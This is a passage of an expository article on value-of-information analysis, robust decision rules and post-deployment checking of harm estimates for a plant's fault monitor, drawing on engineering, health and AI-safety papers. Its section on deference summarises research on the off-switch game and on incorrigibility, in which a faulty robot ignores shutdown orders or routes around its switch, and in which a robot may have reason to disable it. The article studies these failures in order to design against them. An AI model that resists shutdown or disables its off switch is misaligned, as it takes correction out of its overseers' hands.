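At 50%, the damage causes nearly all the variance, but learning its size is worth nothing. At 2%, the cost of a stop causes most of the variance, but the monitor should let the process run whatever the cost and the damage are.

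If the cost of a stop is known to be 10, learning $B$ has value only for alarms between 3.6% and 25%. Its value peaks at about 3.3 units for alarms at 7.1%, where stopping and running are equally good on average. If a plant's alarms are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average value is 0.29 units per alarm, or 57 units a year for a plant with 200 alarms a year. A laboratory test that costs 40 could therefore be worth buying, while one that costs 100 would take about two years to pay for itself.

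Learning two inputs together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. At 10%, learning the cost of a stop is worth nothing by itself and learning the damage is worth 2 units, but learning both is worth 2.44. If the damage is 100 units, for example, the monitor should stop the process when a stop costs 6 and let it run when a stop costs 14. A builder who dismisses every input that is worth nothing by itself could therefore miss a useful pair.

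Some analyses use the term "expected value of perfect information" for a different quantity. *Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks* reports a value of about 0.12 for the level of staff training, which is the expected change in the probability of a long delay once the training level is known. The calculation the paper describes includes no choice between actions, so the figure is closer to a measure of influence than to a value of information.

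### A flood basin and a nuclear waste site

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) applies both measures to a possible flood basin on the Danube. Building the basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million of damage, so building it was the better choice under the paper's model. Of the three uncertain inputs the paper reports, the most important was the ratio of indirect damage, such as lost business, to direct damage. Its Sobol index was 0.34, and it would be worth €215,000 to learn its true value. Dike height had an index of 0.05, but it would be worth only €200 to learn its true value.

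These figures assumed that future benefits count 2% less with each year of delay. When the researchers lowered this discount rate to 1%, the basin's net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the value of learning any input fell to almost zero. The Sobol indices stayed the same. The numbers are unsuitable for deciding about the basin, because they come from an unfinished model and a simplified choice, but they show how little one can learn about a decision from the indices.

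In their second case, experts had supplied the uncertain inputs. Switzerland had three possible sites for storing nuclear waste underground, and the model calculated the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The speed at which the rock is rising strongly affected that chance at every site. But Nördlich Lägern had the lowest chance across the experts' whole range of speeds, so learning the actual speed wouldn't help choose between the sites. The same was true of all the other inputs, and Straub and colleagues conclude that more data on them wouldn't change which site is safest from erosion. Erosion was one of 13 criteria in the real selection.

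### What an imperfect test is worth

The value of information is calculated as if the builder learns the exact truth, so no test can be worth more. Suppose a test for whether the monitor's $B$ is 30 is right 80% of the time. At a 10% chance of a fault, the monitor should let the process run when the test is positive. This avoids the loss of 6 in four-fifths of the cases where $B$ is 30, which saves an average of 1.6 units per alarm. But the test is also positive in a fifth of the cases where $B$ is 270, and missing the gain of 18 in those cases loses an average of 1.2 units per alarm. The test is therefore worth 0.4 units per alarm, compared with 2 for learning the exact truth.

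*Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* makes the same comparison for treatments after a stroke. Perfect knowledge of every input would be worth €8,959 per patient. Before subtracting its cost, a new trial would be worth between €1,697 and €7,549 per patient depending on its size, and each additional group of participants would add less value than the one before.

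### Ranges that are too narrow

All these calculations rely on the experts' ranges, which are often too narrow because experts are overconfident. Suppose the monitor's experts say that $B$ is equally likely to be 60, 90 or 135, when their knowledge supports only a wider range, with 30, 90 and 270 equally likely.

| Chance of a fault | Best action, justified range | Value of learning $B$ | Best action, narrow range | Apparent value of learning $B$ |
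|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | run | 1.33 | run | 0 |
| 8% | stop | 2.93 | run | 0.53 |
| 10% | stop | 2.00 | stop | 1.00 |
| 20% | stop | 0.67 | stop | 0 |
| 50% | stop | 0 | stop | 0 |

At 10%, the narrow range halves the apparent value of learning $B$. At 5% and 20%, it makes a useful test look worthless. It also reverses the decision at 8%, because leaving out the possibility that $B$ is 270 lowers the average $B$ from 130 to 95, which raises the threshold from 7.1% to 9.5%.

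Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) explain in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that narrowing a range around the same average can't raise the value of information when payoffs change linearly with the uncertain quantity, as they do here. They also give a counterexample in which an action is worthwhile only if the quantity is close to its expected value, so doing nothing is better when the quantity is uncertain enough. Overconfident experts then overstate the chance that research would favour acting, which makes the research look more valuable than it is.

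The builder should therefore repeat the analysis with wider ranges, especially before cancelling a test that appears to be worth nothing. If the experts have answered seed questions, the builder can use their results to judge roughly how much wider the ranges should be. This check would make the Swiss conclusion more convincing, since a value of zero could mean either that the best site is clear or that the experts' ranges left out the cases where another site would be better.

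### Inputs from the same expert

Simulations often draw each input independently, but an engineer who overestimates repairs may overestimate clean-up too. Suppose the damage that a stop prevents consists of repairs and clean-up, each equally likely to be 20, 50 or 140 units. If the two are always equal, the total is 40, 100 or 280, as before, and learning it is worth 2 units at a 10% chance of a fault. If the simulation draws them independently, high and low values partly cancel out, and learning the total appears to be worth only 1.33 units.

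Dependence can also make an input matter less. Suppose an engineer's estimates of both $B$ and $C$ might be three times too high or three times too low. If both are off by the same factor, the threshold stays at 10%, and learning that factor wouldn't change any decision. A simulation that varied the two independently would produce thresholds from 1.2% to 50%.

One precaution is to pick one expert at random in each draw and use all of that expert's figures together. This keeps the figures consistent with each other, but it doesn't capture how one expert's uncertainties about different quantities depend on each other. To capture that, the builder can ask the expert a conditional question, such as "If repairs turned out to cost 140 units, what would you then expect clean-up to cost?"

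Some questions rule out dependence. Ewen and colleagues told their experts to treat each pathogen separately and not to assume that a bird had two infections at once. That keeps the questions manageable, but it leaves out cases where one disease makes another more dangerous. The most widely used methods of estimating Sobol indices also cannot handle dependence, as *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) points out, but researchers have developed alternatives that can.

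If nobody knows how strongly two inputs are related, Iskandar suggests calculating the value of information under each assumption that fits the evidence and reporting the lowest and highest results. For repairs and clean-up, the range is 1.33 to 2. A test that revealed the exact total would be worth buying under either assumption if it cost 1 unit per alarm, but at 1.6 units it would be worth buying only if the two inputs rise and fall together. When the information is perfect, the lowest value always comes from one of the listed assumptions, but the highest may come from a mixture of them.

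### Assumptions that no range covers

Varying the inputs can't reveal an error in the formula that combines them. The monitor's formula, for example, leaves out any harm from restarting the process. If 3% of restarts cause a fault that does 100 units of harm, each stop adds an average of 3 units of harm, and the threshold rises from 10% to 13%. No one-way analysis or simulation would have revealed this, because the model had no input for restart faults.

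Timing has the same problem. Whether damage builds up steadily or comes all at once at a deadline heavily affects when the monitor should ask an operator before acting. A builder who assumed steady damage and varied only its rate would never consider the deadline case.

The remedy is to run the analysis with each plausible structure. Sometimes the choice of structure doesn't change the conclusion. *Cost-effectiveness of nivolumab plus ipilimumab versus lenvatinib or sorafenib* tried 625 combinations of survival models for a liver-cancer treatment in China, and the treatment was too expensive under all of them. In *Methods for information-sharing in network meta-analysis*, however, the cost of an antibody treatment ranged from £20,542 to £55,316 per quality-adjusted life year, depending on how the researchers combined evidence from different sources. That range is wide enough to change whether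 a health service should adopt the treatment.

In Tulloch, Nicol and Bunnefeld (2017), *Quantifying the expected value of uncertain management choices for over-abundant Greylag Geese*, a change of structure reversed a recommendation that relied partly on expert estimates. Counts of wintering geese in Scotland's Orkney Islands rose from 1,039 in 1990 to 67,540 in 2013, and the birds were damaging crops. The researchers considered six explanations for the increase and six possible responses. Experts estimated how likely each response was to halt the increase if each explanation were true.

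The researchers then weighted the explanations by how well they fitted the counts, and the best response was to increase the area of low-quality habitat. When they gave all six explanations equal weight, the best response was culling. The experts' estimates were the same in both calculations, so the comparison shows the effect of the weights and doesn't test for errors in the estimates. Further research into any of the explanations had little value because the data already strongly favoured one. That finding depends on the right explanation being among the six.

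Where the data don't favour one model structure, more precise inputs may be a waste of money. *Decision-grade digital twins for in situ bioremediation of contaminated soil and groundwater* argues that modellers should then not recommend a single best clean-up method and should collect evidence that can distinguish the structures, or proceed only with conservative triggers for action. For the monitor, a pressure test that shows whether the vessel weakens gradually or bursts at a certain point could be more useful than a better estimate of the damage per minute.

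## Limiting the damage when estimates are wrong

Even after a good elicitation and a sensitivity analysis, some important estimates will still be uncertain. The builder can design the system so that errors in them do less damage. Each approach has drawbacks, and most require more expert estimates.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Storing the experts' whole distribution for $B$ instead of only its average would not change the monitor's decision at any alarm. Suppose again that $B$ is equally likely to be 30, 90 or 270. The value of stopping, $pB - (1-p)C$, rises in a straight line with $B$, so its average depends only on the average $B$, which is 130. A monitor that stores all three values therefore has the same threshold, 7.1%, as one that stores only 130. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, note that the average is also enough for systems that plan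 many steps ahead, provided they can't learn more about their reward function.

The distribution of $B$ becomes useful when the monitor can request more information. Suppose $B$ depends on how much coolant is in a tank, and an operator can read the gauge. By the earlier value-of-information calculation, a reading that settles $B$ is worth 2 units per alarm when the chance of a fault is 10%. If the burden of a request is 1 unit, including any damage during the delay, requesting the reading gives a net gain of 1 unit per alarm. With that burden, a request is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is between about 4.6% and 17.5%. A monitor that stored only the average of $B$ would calculate that the reading was worth nothing and would never request it.

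The monitor should also be allowed to ignore the answer. Suppose the operator reports only whether $B$ is 30, and is right 70% of the time. At a 10% chance of a fault, a monitor that had to obey the report would lose 0.4 units per alarm, even if asking were free. Iskandar shows that the same principle applies to systems that plan for the worst case. Free information can't lower the value they can guarantee if they may ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it.

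### Planning for the worst case

A builder who doesn't trust the experts' probabilities might use only their range, 30 to 270, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Whether this makes the monitor cautious depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

Suppose first that a stop prevents all the damage, but a fault might do anything from 40 to 280 units of it. Stopping always loses 10 units, and running could lose up to $280p$ on average, so the monitor should stop when the chance of a fault is above 3.6%. Now suppose that a fault always does 280 units of damage, but a stop might prevent as little as 40 of them. Running loses $280p$ on average, and stopping could lose up to $10 + 240p$, so the monitor should stop only when the chance is above 25%. $B$ ranges from 30 to 270 in both cases, but at a 10% chance of a fault, the same rule leads to a stop in the first case and not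 in the second. An instruction to "be cautious when in doubt" therefore doesn't help a builder when both acting and not acting can do harm.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. At a 10% chance of a fault, the largest regret is 6 units for stopping (if $B$ is 30) and 18 for running (if $B$ is 270), so the monitor should stop. For a choice between two actions like this one, the rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range, here 150.

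The last column of the table shows how much each rule loses per alarm compared with using the average $B$, if the three values are equally likely and alarm probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Rule | Threshold | Average loss per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| use the average $B$ | 7.1% | 0 |
| smallest worst-case loss, damage from a fault uncertain | 3.6% | 0.09 |
| smallest worst-case loss, effect of a stop uncertain | 25% | 2.2 |
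| minimax regret | 6.25% | 0.006 |

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to systems that plan many steps ahead. Experts give a lower and an upper bound for each reward, and a program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If that maximum is 5 units, no other policy can do more than 5 units better, as long as the true rewards are within the bounds. Regan and Boutilier find that planning for the worst possible rewards tends to be too conservative. Minimax regret penalises a policy only where another policy would have done better with the same rewards, but it takes much more computation because the program has to assume the same set of rewards at every step.

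Their method narrows the bounds with yes-or-no questions, which are easier for experts than giving exact values. For an alarm at 10%, the builder could ask, "Is $B$ at least 90?" Stopping if the answer is yes and running if it is no removes all the regret at that alarm, even though the exact value of $B$ is still unknown. Regan and Boutilier report that very imprecise rewards can be enough for a good or even optimal policy if the questions focus on the rewards that matter.

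Minimax regret is sensitive to the ends of the range. If one expert raises the top of the range from 270 to 1,000, the monitor's threshold falls from 6.25% to 1.9%, no matter how unlikely 1,000 is. Someone still has to decide which values are too improbable to include.

### Limits on the probability of harm

The builder could also set a limit on harm instead of weighing it against other things. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, describe learning algorithms that accept such limits. They call them *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The algorithm must satisfy

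$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm produces from them, and $g$ is a measure of bad behaviour that is above zero when the policy breaks the limit. The user chooses $g$ and also $\delta$, the largest acceptable chance of getting a policy that breaks the limit. If the data don't support any policy strongly enough, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

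Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. A simple formula calculated the insulin dose before each meal, and the algorithm could adjust how much insulin the formula gave for the carbohydrate in the meal and how much it gave to correct high blood sugar. Using records of days on which these two settings had varied, the algorithm estimated how each of a short list of alternatives would have performed. It kept only those that it could predict with confidence would not increase low blood sugar, then picked the best of them.

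The standard and Seldonian algorithms had the same reward function, which penalised blood sugar readings below 108 mg/dL twice as heavily as readings equally far above it. Over 200 trials, the standard algorithm often chose settings that increased low blood sugar despite the penalty. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found better settings with one to five months of data. The researchers present this as a proof of principle, not as a treatment ready for patients.

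The experiment shows that a limit can protect against a policy that looks good only because of luck in the data. But the limit was relative to the existing treatment, so a patient who already had many lows could keep having just as many. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework can't prevent bad behaviour that the user never considered.

#### The limit is an expert's number too

Choosing a limit still requires harm estimates. The insulin algorithm measured low blood sugar by squaring how far each reading fell below 108. An hour at 54 therefore counted as much as four hours at 81, although 81 is well within the usual target range. A clinician could dispute that trade-off weight.

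Suppose a safety manager decides that the monitor must not let the process run when the chance of a fault is above 2%. With $C$ at 10, that limit implies a $B$ of 490 units, more than five times the engineers' estimate of 90. Economists call the rate implied by a limit its *shadow price*. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (2026) uses shadow prices to calculate how much the best achievable outcome would improve if a limit were slightly looser. A builder who works out the shadow price can ask the manager whether a fault is really as bad as the limit implies.

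Even a simple fixed rule includes such a judgment. In their diabetes simulator, Kwon and colleagues block a second insulin dose within 60 minutes of the last one. The rule prevents doses from piling up, but it also delays a dose that a patient might need after 50 minutes.

Still, limits have the practical advantage that a doctor can demand no more episodes of low blood sugar than now without saying how many hours of high blood sugar are as bad as one episode.

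#### Rare harms and missing defaults

Enforcing a limit on a rare harm takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a harm has less than a 1% chance of happening each day, the builder needs 299 days without a case. An earlier version of the Seldonian work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), includes algorithms that use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for almost any distribution of data. With that bound, the same limit would take about 15,000 days. The paper concedes that such algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical.

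The insulin algorithm used Student's t-test instead, which needs less data but assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. That assumption can fail badly for a harm that either happens or doesn't. After 60 days without the harm, the t-test would put the upper limit on its risk at zero, even though a harm with a 1% daily chance has a 55% chance of not appearing in 60 days.

When the insulin algorithm finds no solution, the patient keeps the current settings. The monitor has no such neutral option, because it must either stop the process or let it run. If both actions break a limit, the builder still has to compare the two harms.

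Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose limiting AI agents by checking each action separately. The system keeps several theories of how the world works and updates their probabilities as data come in. For each proposed action, it multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory, then judges the action by the theory with the highest product.

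Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of harm from an action is 1%, 4% and 5% under them, respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 2.3%. The system instead uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest product of probability and harm, which is the second theory's 4%. If the acceptable level is 3%, the system blocks an action that the average would have allowed. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the system's figure is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered, and people still have to set the acceptable level.

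### Making the system defer to people

A system could also treat its own estimates as uncertain and let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this with the *off-switch game*. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person but doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

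A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action only if $U$ is positive. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

$\Delta$ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$. In this game, $\Delta$ is a version of the value of information. If the chance of a fault is 10% and the monitor proposes a stop to an operator who knows $B$, $\Delta$ is 2 units, the same as the value of the answer about the coolant.

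People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 k - |\mu|\,q.$$

Here $k$ is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with $U$, and $q$ is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring helps when the robot is very uncertain and the person judges well. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by deferring, and does worse by deferring if the person ever makes a harmful mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a machine with no uncertainty and a person who makes errors.

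In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified were more likely to defer but less useful, and they lost more usefulness when they had more actions to choose from. A builder therefore can't solve the problem of wrong estimates by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

Deference can also fail when the robot and the person have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may then have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For instance, the monitor might have a pressure reading that the operator can't see, and calculate that the operator's decision would be worse than its own. Giving the person more information can even make the robot defer less.

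### When the system's prior is wrong

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot defers only if its uncertainty is of the right kind. An off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and the mistake could be in the part of the program that makes the robot defer.

Carey illustrates this with a game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, so that the risky action seems to be worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain which value is right, but both are greater than 1, so it ignores any order to take the safe action or shut down.

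The action is disastrous in half of these cases, or 5% of all games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in a game, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

If the robot's program instead forces it to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and gains 1, while a faulty one shuts down and gains 0, for an average of 0.9. But Carey also shows two ways this fix can fail. If the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, the faulty version takes that route. If the builder adds a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot shuts down and achieves nothing.

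The two papers are consistent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs are correct, and they list wrong models as a subject for later work. Carey's game is invented, so its 10% error rate doesn't indicate how common such errors are. The objection is still serious for harm estimates, because overconfident experts can give a range so narrow that a useful answer looks worthless, and the system can then fail to ask for help when it should.

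Carey recommends relying on one small, verified part to carry out shutdown orders, rather than on the whole program being correct. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent separate safety objectives in a fixed order of priority, which also avoids depending on uncertainty about the goal.

In a plant, the small, verified part could be an emergency button wired directly to the process. The button should stop the process itself, because switching off only the monitor lets any fault continue. In the off-switch game, by contrast, switching off is harmless.

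### Updating the estimates after deployment

Once the monitor is running, its builder can compare the estimates with what happens. For each alarm, the log should record the fault probability, the harm estimates in use, the action taken, whether the fault was real, the damage and the cost of any stop. Predictions have to go into the log before anyone knows the result, or people may adjust them to match it.

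Bayes' rule shows how far a new observation should move an estimate. The new probability of each possible value of $B$ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of the observation if that value were right. Suppose the monitor misses a fault and the loss exceeds 150 units. The engineers had already judged how likely such a loss would be under each value of $B$.

| Value of $B$ | Probability before | Chance of a loss above 150 | Probability after a loss above 150 | Probability after a smaller loss |
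|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.3% | 5% | 5% | 47.5% |
| 90 | 33.3% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 270 | 33.3% | 75% | 75% | 12.5% |
| **Average $B$** | 130 | | 222 | 84 |
| **Threshold** | 7.1% | | 4.3% | 10.6% |

A single fault moves the threshold a long way here because the experts started out so uncertain. The third column is also expert judgment, so an error there would distort the update. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so if the true $B$ is 1,000 and the experts gave that value zero probability, the monitor will never reach it, however many expensive faults occur. The builder should therefore assign some probability to values outside the experts' range.

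The builder should schedule reviews of the estimates, perhaps once a year, and also review them after any serious fault or change to the equipment. If a plant has one unstopped fault every five years, most annual reviews will have no new losses to examine. Reviewers can still check assumptions, such as whether the relief valve that the engineers relied on is still there.

### Prevented harms leave no data

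A successful stop removes the evidence of how much harm it prevented. Suppose the monitor stops the process at 100 alarms, each with a 20% chance of being real. Without the stops, about 20 faults would have done 2,000 units of damage, but none of that damage appears in the log. A manager might conclude that the engineers had exaggerated and lower $B$ from 90 to 30. The threshold would rise to 25%, and the monitor would let the process run at the next 100 alarms like these, losing on average 1,000 units more than if it had stopped the process each time.

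Hospitals have a similar problem with programs that predict illness. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors treating patients in response to a program's warnings. The program's true accuracy stayed the same, but its measured accuracy fell as treatment prevented more of the predicted illnesses. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of warnings that were correct was off by about 65% of its true value.

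An overly pessimistic estimate can be dangerous because acting on it can cause the harm it predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical program that decides who should receive a treatment that uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood. The program predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, so the hospital, which requires at least 10%, doesn't treat them. They die, and after retraining on these deaths the program predicts a 0% chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a program can remain accurate after deployment while its use harms patients. A close match between predicted and observed harm is therefore not enough to show that a system's estimates are good.

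Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, can fill part of the gap. After every stop, a technician could check whether the valve had stuck, how high the pressure had risen and whether the relief valve had opened. These observations test the early steps in the engineers' reasoning, but not their estimate of the final loss. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests a similar approach for outcomes that take a long time to appear, such as checking predictions of 5-day survival for early warning of problems with a program that predicts 30-day survival. Anyone using either method has to assume that the early sign is a good guide to the final harm.

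A trial provides more direct evidence. The monitor could let the process run at some randomly chosen alarms where it would normally stop it. If $B$ really is 90, letting the process run at an 11% alarm loses 1 unit more on average than stopping it. About nine such alarms would include one real fault, so the builder would lose about 9 extra units for each fault observed. At 50% alarms, the extra loss would be 80 units per fault. The builder should therefore run such trials only near the threshold, and never where a fault could kill somebody. Ansari and colleagues raise the same ethical concern about withholding a program's warnings from randomly chosen patients.

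A company with many plants could instead assign whole plants at random to the old or the new estimates. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this kind of trial for hospitals because it measures a program's effect on patients, not just its accuracy. They acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the program may be out of date.

Statistical correction doesn't require withholding anything. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many illnesses the extra treatment prevented and add them back, which recovered the program's true accuracy in their simulations. The method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and it assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both who gets treated and who falls ill. It could help check the monitor's fault detector, but it can't check $B$ in the same way, because the correction would require knowing how much damage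 a stop prevents, which is what the builder is trying to find out.

The choice of monitoring method can change how a system is judged. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six ways of monitoring a program that predicts hospital readmissions and found that some performed better than others. The builder should choose the method before the monitor goes into service, while it is still possible to arrange inspections and trials.
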